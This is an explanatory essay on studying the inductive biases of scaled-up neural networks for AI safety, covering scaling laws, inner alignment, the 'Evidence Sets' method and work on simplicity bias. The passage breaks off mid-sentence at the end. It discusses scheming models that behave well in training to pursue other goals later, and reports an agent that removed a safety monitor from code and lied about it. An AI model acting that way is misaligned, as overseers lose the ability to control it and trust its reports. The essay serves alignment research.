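# Studying the inductive biases of scaled-up AI systems as a route to safety

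## What are prosaic AI, the scaling hypothesis and inductive bias?

Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead a machine-learning system to settle on one solution rather than another when its training data would allow either. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have proposed studying these tendencies in today's systems to predict the behavior of much more powerful ones in situations where nobody has tested them. The proposal only makes sense if the powerful systems will resemble today's fairly closely, so it depends on a particular view of how advanced AI will be developed.

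### How a neural network learns

The systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn an input, such as a picture or some text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average over many examples. Training means lowering the loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In SGD, the computer takes a small random batch of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats.

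Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to bring out a particular behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the network produces answers or actions, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a position paper on the risks of advanced AI, assumes that developers will build human-level systems by pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores are based on people's judgements.

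Many networks are also overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly in many different ways. SGD reaches one of these solutions, but the training loss alone does not determine which, because it is the same for all of them.

### Prosaic AI and the scaling hypothesis

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the term "prosaic" AI in 2016. He meant advanced AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic AI could use faster chips, better optimisers and cleverer ways of collecting data, but not a new theory of reasoning.

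The scaling hypothesis is a bolder claim about how prosaic AI might arrive. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay responding to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. Branwen's strong version of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a type of network that scales well, they need only train ever larger versions on ever more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. The weak version, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece can then be scaled up. This version leaves more room for systems that learn differently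 from today's.

The argument for the strong version is based on text prediction. A network can reduce its loss a long way by learning which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together. After these easy gains, it can only remove the remaining errors, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, by representing something about the world. Branwen admits that this argument alone had never convinced him, since a network might need impossible amounts of data or never get beyond surface patterns, but GPT-3's results changed his mind.

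### Scaling laws

It is easy to run the scaling hypothesis together with scaling laws, which are measurements. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. When data and computing power are plentiful, the curve is

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

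where $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that merely encode vocabulary and word position) and $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Taken at face value, halving the loss through size alone would require roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar curves hold for the amount of data and of compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The network's shape mattered surprisingly little: a network of six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

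These scaling laws are fitted to data, and the fitted numbers change with the setting. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

More importantly for safety, a scaling law predicts loss, and loss is a poor description of behaviour. In Branwen's example, one model guesses between "he" and "she" at random and another always gets the pronoun right. Any reader would spot the difference at once, yet it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen also extrapolated the curve to a hypothetical successor to GPT-3 and asked what new abilities the lower loss would bring. He answered that he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

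Later work has removed some of that ignorance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clean trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that if the mix of pretraining data stays fixed, models that reach the same loss have similar abilities, even when their architectures differ. But both findings concern scores on existing tasks. Scaling laws give good reason to expect that larger networks will predict text better, which lends the scaling hypothesis some support, but they are little help in predicting what those networks will do in circumstances unlike any test.

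### What an inductive bias is

The standard definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) defines a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the training examples. The word does not imply prejudice or error. Mitchell also proved, as Ting (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, that a learner with no bias can do no better than memorise. When a learner must answer yes or no about an example it has never seen, every rule that fits the training data and gives "yes" is matched by another that gives "no" and is identical everywhere else. Unless the learner prefers some rules to others, the data give no reason to choose either answer.

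The introductory site AISafety.info illustrates inductive bias with someone who records their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The result is tolerable between the points, but beyond them it predicts that the person's energy will fall forever. The method's inductive bias is that almost any curve it can produce keeps rising or falling outside the data.

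A classifier of coloured shapes illustrates the same point for neural networks. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, uses this example in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) and credits it to his fellow researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose a network is trained on pictures of blue discs, which belong to class A, and red squares, which belong to class B, and learns to sort them perfectly. When it is then shown a red disc, it will answer B if it has learned to sort by colour and A if it has learned to sort by shape. Both rules make no mistakes in training, so the training data cannot have determined which one the network learned. Whatever did is by definition an inductive bias. Hubinger asserts that networks always pick colour, but he offers no experiment to support this, and a faint tint on a boldly outlined shape might well reverse the result. The example illustrates inductive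 bias whichever rule the network learns.

### The same idea as a matter of odds

Bayesian probability gives inductive bias a more exact form. Let $f$ and $g$ be two functions that a network might compute, and let $D$ be the training data. Each function has a prior probability, which is its probability before the data come in. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them afterwards:

$$\frac{P(f \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid f)}{P(D \mid g)} \times \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}$$

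The first fraction on the right compares how well the two functions fit the data. If both fit perfectly, the observed labels have probability 1 under each, so the fraction equals 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, which is why the inductive bias can be read as the prior.

A miniature version of the coloured-shapes classifier shows where such a prior could come from. Let $c$ be +1 for blue and −1 for red, and let $s$ be +1 for a disc and −1 for a square. The classifier has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and outputs "A" whenever $3uc + vs$ is positive. (The 3 makes colour a stronger signal than form.) If $3|u|$ is larger than $|v|$, the classifier classifies by colour; otherwise it classifies by form. When $u$ and $v$ are drawn at random from the same bell curve, centred on zero, about 40% of draws give the correct colour rule and about 10% the correct form rule. The remaining half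 give the same two rules with the labels swapped.

The training pictures eliminate that remaining half. Colour then has about 80% of the probability and form about 20%, the same four-to-one odds as before. Ten thousand more blue discs would not change these odds, but a single labelled red disc would show whether the label depends on colour or form.

SGD adjusts parameters step by step instead of drawing them at random until some fit, and this changes the result in the small model. The colour input is three times as large as the form input, so each training step moves $u$ three times as far as $v$. After enough steps, the colour term dominates from any starting point, so a four-in-five chance under random drawing becomes a certainty under SGD. Researchers have to measure how far the two procedures diverge in real networks. Hubinger cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which the results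 were fairly similar.

Pretraining a language model on a huge body of text does not bring the loss to zero. The formula still applies, but the first fraction now matters a great deal. If $f$ predicts text better than $g$ by 0.001 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), the advantage over 30,000 tokens is 30 bits, enough to outweigh prior odds of a billion to one. Models train on vastly more text than that, so inductive bias decides between $f$ and $g$ only when they predict the data equally well, or nearly so.

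### Where biases come from

Architecture, the fixed layout of the calculation, is the most obvious source of inductive bias. Ting contrasts convolutional and fully connected networks for images. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole picture, which builds in the assumption that a local pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. A fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, has almost no such assumption built in, so it needs far more data.

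Initialisation, the random setting of the parameters before training, makes some functions more likely than others, as it did in the miniature classifier. The optimiser also favours some functions over others, as SGD did in that example. The training objective can also favour one of two solutions that give equally good answers. For example, developers often add a small penalty on large parameters, which may be lower for one solution than for the other.

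Data fit awkwardly on the list, since Mitchell defined bias as whatever goes beyond agreement with the data. But training a network on the same examples in a different order can produce a different result. What counts as bias also depends on the stage of training. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on a few thousand conversations starts from parameters that pretraining has already shaped. Many ways of generalizing from those conversations would fit them equally well, and pretraining helps determine which one the model adopts. The pretraining data are therefore a source of bias in fine-tuning, and probably a very large one.

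### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers often divide their problem in two, a division Hubinger explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model that pursues that objective, rather than some other goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in training.

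In his example, a developer rewards a model for reaching the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. Later the model faces larger mazes with the arrow in the middle. It may be unable to navigate them, which is a failure of ability. It may go to the end, as the developer hoped. Or it may go to the arrow. In the last case the objective was correct and the model is competent, but it learned the wrong goal, and the developer could not have discovered this by watching it in the small mazes.

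This is the coloured-shapes problem with goals in place of labels. When two goals produce identical behaviour throughout training, only inductive bias can determine which one the model acquires, so inductive bias matters mainly for inner alignment. Outer alignment is mostly a different problem. If the developer had mistakenly rewarded the model for reaching the arrow, a model that learned exactly that goal would still be wrong, and a better understanding of SGD would not have corrected the reward. The two problems overlap somewhat, because whether a model trained on mostly sound rewards extends the few mistakes to new cases also depends on its biases.

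Hubinger's account also assumes that the model has a goal in a fairly strong sense, meaning that it internally searches through possible plans and selects among them by some criterion. A network might instead run on a collection of habits, with no such search. Its behavior in the larger maze would still depend on which solution training happened to produce, out of those that fit the small mazes.

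In the maze, the developer can easily fix the problem by moving the arrow around during training so that the two goals require different behavior. Scheming (the "deceptive alignment" of Hubinger's title) is when a model behaves well in training as a means to pursue other goals later. It has no obvious equivalent fix, because a scheming model would go to the end of the maze wherever the developer put the arrow.

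## Why would the scaling hypothesis make inductive biases a target for safety research?

When no training example separates a good model from a bad one, a developer who wants to know which of them training will produce has to understand the training process itself. Whether researchers can gain that understanding years ahead, from models much weaker than the ones they worry about, depends on an argument with five premises:

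1. Developers will build advanced AI by scaling up existing machine-learning methods.
2. The training data will leave open how such a system behaves in some new situations that matter, because several solutions will fit the data about equally well.
3. Inductive biases settle what the data leave open.
4. Researchers can study those biases now, in the networks they already have.
5. What they find will still hold for much larger systems.

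If all five hold, research on today's networks can tell developers something about how advanced AI will behave where nobody has tested it.

### What the scaling hypothesis supports

The first premise is almost a restatement of the scaling hypothesis. The hypothesis also gives some support to the last premise, because it implies that an advanced system would be a much larger version of today's networks, trained in the same kind of way.

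The scaling hypothesis does not support the claim that training data leave behaviour open, and in one respect it suggests the opposite. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen explains the benefits of size by picturing a large network as many smaller models that compete to predict the data. Models that memorise or rely on surface patterns learn fastest and do well early on. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so on a small dataset a lookup table takes less space. But the internet contains far too many sums to store. With enough data, the simplest model that predicts them all is one that does arithmetic.

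If Branwen is right, richer data determine more of what a model learns and leave less to inductive bias. This should work well for abilities that many training examples require, such as addition. It helps much less when two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training example, and inner alignment is about which of those goals the model learns.

Branwen's explanation also casts doubt on the premise that findings will carry over to larger systems. According to this explanation, a small network with little data tends to learn shortcuts, while a large one with rich data tends to learn general rules. Anyone who expected the large network to share the small one's tendency would have been wrong. The two networks are alike only in a more abstract way, in that both learn the easiest solution that fits their data. So the scaling hypothesis implies that developers will keep training networks in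 much the same way, but researchers still have to work out which descriptions of the results will hold for larger networks.

Inductive biases settle what the data leave open by definition, since Mitchell's term covers any basis for choosing between generalizations other than agreement with the examples. This premise is informative only if the biases are regular enough to describe. If the choice among generalizations that fit the data equally well varied with the random starting parameters, "inductive bias" would mean little more than chance.

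A university laboratory can study inductive biases by training a small language model twenty times and changing one part of the training setup each time, which nobody can afford to do with the largest models. But some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, including scheming, may require abilities that small models lack.

### Christiano's reasons for working on prosaic AI

Christiano made his case for studying prosaic AI in 2016, well before GPT-3, and his argument did not require the scaling hypothesis to be true or even likely. He put the chance that people would build prosaic AI able to replicate human behaviour at more than 10%, which he thought was more than enough to justify the work. He argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, it is more likely to be prosaic, and that early alignment work matters most in that case. He guessed that an hour of such work is perhaps ten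 times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI takes longer. He also expected the work to be useful even if people never built prosaic AI, since whatever they built instead would probably use many of the same techniques.

He was not much troubled by not knowing the details of future systems. Suppose that each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and that the most likely design has probability $p$. Researchers who work only on that design have a chance $p$ of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most $1/p$ times as productive. With four equally likely designs, they lose at most a factor of four in productivity, which is a large loss but not a reason to wait.

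Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that showing nobody can solve a problem requires ruling out every possible solution, and that no argument he had seen was close to rigorous enough to do this. He added that if alignment were infeasible, it would be vital to know, because the world would then have to rely on coordination between developers to avoid catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also said that many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, which inclines him to think that AI safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy.

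This is a strong case for early work on prosaic AI, but a weaker one for studying inductive biases. Christiano hoped for alignment methods that would work with any architecture or optimiser, but inductive biases come largely from those two things. His argument doesn't depend on findings about today's networks holding for larger ones, so it gives no reason to think they will.

### Evidence sets

*Evidence Sets* (2021) attempts to turn the argument into a method. It appeared on 16 December on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Its pseudonymous author, bayesian_kitten, wrote it under Hubinger's mentorship in a training programme for new alignment researchers and described it as exploratory work that took about 60 to 80 hours.

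Experienced machine-learning researchers have intuitions about what networks tend to do, and the author wanted to write down the basis of those intuitions. An evidence set is a list of findings about how networks learn, each graded for how well supported it is and whether it should still hold at larger scale. The author hoped that a large, connected list would give some understanding of networks whose inner workings are still obscure.

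The author explained which kinds of AI the method would suit using three views from Dafoe's essay *AI Governance* (2020), which describes them roughly as follows. On the superintelligence view, the main concern is an AI agent with abilities vastly beyond those of people, perhaps after a very rapid takeoff. The AI ecology view involves many kinds of systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations, which together outperform people at important tasks. The third view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, comparable to steam power or electricity, that could shift military power or cut the cost of surveillance without being an agent. Dafoe does not regard these views as mutually exclusive, and someone who mainly fears superintelligence may still need the third to understand the world in which it would emerge.

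*Evidence Sets* described the study of inductive biases as well suited to systems arising from the scaling hypothesis. It placed these systems closer to general-purpose technology than to superintelligence, because it was unclear how a tool would become an agent. It suggested that the method might also help with an ecology of systems, but found no clear way to apply existing research to superintelligent agents that can alter themselves.

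That placement no longer fits well. Dafoe's pictures describe what AI does to the world and say little about how developers train it, so a single large network could appear in all three. Developers have also learned to turn language models into agents. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its model GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). Scaled-up tools now raise some of the worries that the author set aside as belonging to superintelligence. The method has to work for agents too if it is to help with those worries.

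#### How the list works

The author read papers on pretraining and fine-tuning, on generalisation, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to fool a network. Each claimed effect then received a grade for support, from "definitely real" through "seems real" to "unknown", and a judgement about whether it would persist or strengthen in larger models. The author attached a level of confidence to most of the judgements about scale. Effects that looked likely to persist or strengthen were supposed to go on the list. These are some of the entries:

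| Finding | Support | In larger models (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets leave out much of the real world | Definitely real | Does not depend on the model |
| Networks can fit any labels, even random ones | Definitive | Stronger (high) |
| Learning a new task makes a network lose earlier ones | Definitely real | Persists (high) |
| Beyond a perfect fit to the data, bigger networks generalise better | Seems real | Stronger (medium) |
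| Resisting adversarial examples takes a more complex network | Seems real | Persists (medium to high) |
| Networks favour simple functions because of their starting distribution, with little help from SGD | Unknown, major if true | Unknown (low) |
| Networks may switch strategy abruptly during training | Unknown, important if true | Unknown (low) |

The finished list has 14 entries: one about data, three from the work on pretraining, seven about generalisation and three about adversarial examples. The entry on data is a version of the premise that training data leave behaviour open. One of the pretraining entries is about the tools researchers use to look inside networks, not the networks themselves. Several others describe what training *can* produce, such as a network that memorises some examples and generalises from the rest. To tell a developer what training *will* produce, an entry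 has to state which solutions training tends to find. The broadest such claim on the list, that training tends to find simple functions, has the weakest grades.

That entry and the one on abrupt switches also break the author's own rule, since nobody knew whether the effects would persist as models scaled. It still made sense to include them, because an effect that would matter a great deal if true deserves attention before anyone has confirmed it. But readers can't treat the list as established facts about large models.

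The grades were one person's judgement, and he revised them quickly in response to criticism. The post originally included a "gradual change" bias, the claim that a single SGD update does not shift a network from one strategy to a completely different one. Branwen asked in the comments why a tiny change to every parameter couldn't do this, given that a tiny change to an image can turn a network's answer from "cat" to "dog". If a model rates two actions almost equally, a small change is enough to make it choose the other one. The author agreed, moved the entry to a section headed "Mistakes", and added abrupt switches to the list.

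#### What the list is for

One proposed use of the list is to test theories of how networks generalise. A fully developed theory should explain everything on the list, so a well-supported entry can refute a theory that conflicts with it. For example, researchers have led SGD to solutions that generalise badly by training a network first on random labels and then on the real ones, so any theory on which SGD always finds a good solution must be wrong.

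An evidence set can also rule out claims about what a training process will produce. Hubinger had proposed that developers write a "training story", an account of what kind of model they want and why their training should produce it. An evidence set can contradict the explanation of why the training should work. For example, if a developer claims that a model that generalises well cannot also have memorised errors in its data, the entry on memorisation is enough to reject the claim.

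The mistake about gradual change shows how much this use depends on the quality of the entries. The author told Branwen that the idea came from a discussion with Hubinger about catching scheming as it starts. A developer would inspect a model during training, watch for the moment it switched to a different strategy, and ask why. The plan looks promising if strategies change gradually. The original list would have supported it, but the list counted against it after one exchange of comments. This entry was probably the most directly relevant to scheming.

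The author also suggested that biases could guide the design of alignment methods. Developers would have to accept the strong ones as fixed constraints. They might be able to weaken others, with some loss of performance, if safety required it.

The post acknowledges several limits. The method applies to inner alignment but does not help anyone choose the right objective. It might predict little about the properties that a training process will produce. Unlike some tools for inspecting networks, it is also hard to automate, because someone has to read the papers and decide how much to believe them.

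### Is scaling still working in late 2026?

Studying the inductive biases of today's networks is not worth much if advanced AI turns out to have little in common with them. Those networks have kept improving, at least on the usual measures. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since 2024.

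METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%, which makes little difference to a rise of about sixtyfold. By May, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

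Neither measure shows how much of the improvement comes from scale. More direct evidence appeared on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining results in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported each model's log-perplexity, which is another name for its average loss in predicting the next token, on text that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has now reached values below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to about 45%. (This is a geometric average, so a few very bad guesses pull it down sharply.)

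*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a fit of two straight lines to the scores of 13 models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the same figures as confirmation of that claim.

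He seems to be right that there is no plateau. But the steep line covers only about nine months, and the test data come entirely from OpenAI's own code. The fit also plots loss against time, rather than against compute, parameters or data as a scaling law would, so it cannot separate the effect of bigger training runs from the effect of better methods.

The slow period before February 2026 may be more revealing. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by only about 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold. This suggests that much of the growth came from something other than better pretraining, though a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in ability. One candidate is reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to The Vanguard USA, Pachocki says that reasoning adds ability without lowering perplexity,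 and he lists this as a weakness of his measure. If reasoning accounts for much of the growth, the strong version of the scaling hypothesis fits these years rather poorly, but prosaic AI in Christiano's broader sense fits them well.

The figures are also relevant to the claim that loss is a poor guide to behaviour. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Branwen admitted the same ignorance about a successor to GPT-3 six years earlier, and OpenAI is in much the same position despite having far more data.

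### The critics of scaling

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. This is the most serious objection for anyone who studies inductive biases. If he is right, advanced AI will come from some other kind of system. That system might still be prosaic, if developers build it from neural networks and train it by gradient descent, but much of what researchers have learned about language models might not apply to it. The gains of 2026 make his view less plausible but don't refute it, because a method can improve for years and still stop short of human-level intelligence.

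Other critics accept that the present methods work but doubt that the returns will last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stanford's AI100 study has concluded that scaling is hitting limits, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Stanford AI100 report*. OpenAI released its figures twelve days after her article appeared, and for now they count against the study's conclusion. They cannot settle Ord's forecast, which concerns the years from 2027.

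If progress slowed and developers kept their methods, safety researchers would have more time to study networks that still resembled the advanced ones. But if poor returns led developers to look for new methods, the researchers' findings would go out of date sooner.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam disputes the time horizons instead. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and finds that the models can only handle much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Part of the reason is that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence based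 on the chart, but not to think that scaled deep learning has stopped improving. Naam himself calls the real-world capabilities impressive.

The first premise looks probable if "existing methods" means neural networks, gradient descent and very large amounts of data, but much less probable if it means the 2020 training recipe with only its scale increased.

### How the methods are changing

That difference matters because AI can remain prosaic while the sources of its inductive biases change. Christiano's definition allows for a new optimiser or a new source of data, and either could change which solution training produces.

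Reinforcement learning on long tasks is probably the most important change so far. In pretraining, people have already written the text, and the model receives feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by acting, and on a long task it may receive a score only at the end. When two approaches earn the same score, which one the model learns may depend on which it happened to try more often.

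A toy learner shows how this can happen. It can work carefully or hastily, and both always earn the same reward. It chooses to work carefully with probability $p$. Each time it tries either approach, training moves the probability of that approach a tenth of the way towards 1. A careful attempt therefore raises $p$ by $0.1(1-p)$, and a hasty one lowers it by $0.1p$. The expected change is

$$p \times 0.1(1-p) - (1-p) \times 0.1p = 0$$

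On average, then, $p$ stays where it started. But within a single run, every attempt moves $p$ up or down until one approach has practically all the probability. If pretraining leaves the learner at $p = 0.8$, about 80% of training runs will end with a model that always works carefully, and about 20% with one that always works hastily.

In this simplified case, where the approaches score equally, the reward doesn't affect which one wins. Pretraining sets the odds, so a researcher who perfectly understood its biases could predict how often each approach would win, but not which one a particular model would adopt, because that depends on chance. Real reinforcement learning uses more elaborate updates, and one approach usually scores at least slightly better. If the scorer can't detect the shortcuts in hasty work, the hasty approach may score better.

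Developers also use training recipes that small experiments give them little reason to adopt. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that bring little benefit, or do harm, in small training runs but help more as compute grows. One example is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network work on each token. In numbers he invented for illustration, it is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$. A university laboratory working at the smaller scale would gain almost nothing from the design, while a large developer could hardly do without it. If the laboratory therefore trained an ordinary network, it would be studying a different kind of network from the one whose behaviour it hoped to predict,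 as well as a smaller one. It could copy the large developer's design, but companies do not always publish their designs.

AI systems have begun to contribute to these recipes. In a footnote described by The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. It also says that AI has already had meaningful input into the design of the latest models. Pachocki thinks AI may contribute much more. After OpenAI moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, its models began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. He suggests that deep learning research could go the same way, with a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

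OpenAI has an obvious interest in such forecasts, and there are reasons to doubt this one. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step, so the feedback from AI to better AI is probably too weak today to sustain itself. He finds that running many agents in parallel can solve many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. However, inductive biases could change without the runaway improvement he argues against. A long series of modest adjustments to the data, optimiser and architecture might leave researchers with sound findings about networks that nobody builds any more.

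This is a problem for a method that relies on a person reading papers. AI could do some of that reading and run many of the experiments. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment work, but he thinks this help is unlikely to come fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

Some findings should hold up better than others when training methods change. A network can fit random labels because it has so many parameters, and a new optimiser probably won't change that. A preference that comes from one particular optimiser, or from the way developers set the starting parameters, could disappear when developers change either one. The grades in *Evidence Sets* record whether a finding is likely to hold as systems get larger. To be useful for the systems of 2026, they would also have to record which parts of the training process the finding depends on.

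## What is known about which solutions training prefers?

Since *Evidence Sets* gave weak grades to the claim that networks favour simple functions, researchers have tested it much more rigorously. The dispute is now mostly about whether the bias comes from the architecture and random starting parameters or from SGD. The answer affects whether the bias would persist under a different optimiser.

### Networks can fit random labels

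An older explanation of why trained models work on new data is that they are too inflexible to memorise their training data. A model that can only draw straight lines cannot memorise a thousand scattered points, so if it fits them well, the points probably lie near a line. One measure of this flexibility, or capacity, is Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best model of a given kind can match labels chosen by coin flips. When it is low, a theorem guarantees that the model will do about as well on new data as on its training data.

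Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that capacity could not explain the success of neural networks. They gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on new images, which is no better than guessing. The same network, trained on the true labels with the same settings, scored 85.75% on new images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels, even though its settings had not been adjusted for the task.

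A network that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum, and at the maximum the theorem guarantees nothing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network limited to simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels during training. The network failed only on new images, so it must be able to compute a very wide range of functions. Many of those functions also fit the true labels but would do badly on new images, and ordinary training avoids them.

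Developers use techniques called explicit regularisation to improve generalisation. They may penalise large parameters (weight decay) or train on randomly cropped copies of each image (data augmentation). But when Zhang and colleagues turned both off, accuracy on new images fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

The random-label experiment is compatible with a strong bias towards simplicity, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against one. Random labels have no pattern, so no simple function fits them, and even a learner that always chose the simplest function that fits would have to memorise them. The experiment only rules out a fixed limit on how complex the learned function can be.

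### Bad solutions lie close to good ones

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) found bad functions close to where training starts, so distance alone doesn't seem to explain why training avoids them. They trained a network to read house numbers in street photographs, and it scored 97.1% on new images. Then they trained an identical network from the same starting parameters, but "poisoned" its loss by adding a term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks reached 100% on the training set, but the poisoned one scored only 28.2% on new images. On a toy problem, they started poisoned training from many points along the path of an ordinary run and found a bad solution close to each point.

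Huang and colleagues tried 13 optimisers, including two that do not follow the gradient, and every one found solutions that generalised far better than a linear model with a similar number of parameters. They concluded that the choice of optimiser matters less than the shape of the loss landscape, in which each setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is the height of the ground. Good solutions tend to lie in wide basins, while poisoned solutions, which fit the training data but generalise badly, tend to lie in narrow ones, which would explain why ordinary training misses them.

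A small difference in width between two basins makes a very large difference in volume, because a network has so many parameters. If one basin is 1% wider than another in every direction, and the network has 270,000 parameters, the wider basin has more than $10^{1160}$ times the volume. An optimiser only slightly better than a blind search would almost never end up in the narrower one.

However, a network's starting parameters can override this preference. *Evidence Sets* based its claim that SGD does not always find a good solution on *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019). Liu and colleagues trained a network on randomly labelled copies of the CIFAR-10 images, then switched to the true labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 56.0% on new images, compared with 84.8% for a network that started from random parameters.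 Its parameters also moved much less after the switch than the other network's did during training. SGD had apparently changed the bad solution only enough to fit the true labels.

Weight decay and data augmentation together almost removed the damage, bringing the two networks to 94.2% and 94.7%. Regularisation therefore seems to matter more than the earlier experiment suggested, at least when training starts from a bad initialisation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that pretraining on random labels can also help a network learn a later task, and traced any harm to over-specialisation in the later layers.

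Fine-tuning a language model also starts from parameters that earlier training has shaped. Liu and colleagues studied image classifiers, but their result is a reason to doubt that a language model has lost its earlier tendencies just because it fits the fine-tuning data perfectly.

### Simple functions take up more parameter space

Huang and colleagues explained good generalisation by the volume that solutions occupy in parameter space, but did not explain why good solutions should occupy more volume. One answer starts from the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others.

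In a network with 100 parameters, each either on or off, one function might require particular settings for only 10 of them, while a more complicated function might require 30. Choosing all the settings at random would then produce the simpler function about once in a thousand draws and the more complicated one about once in a billion. The simpler function is more common because it leaves more parameters free to vary.

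Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that real networks behave in a similar way, and that their behaviour roughly obeys the bound

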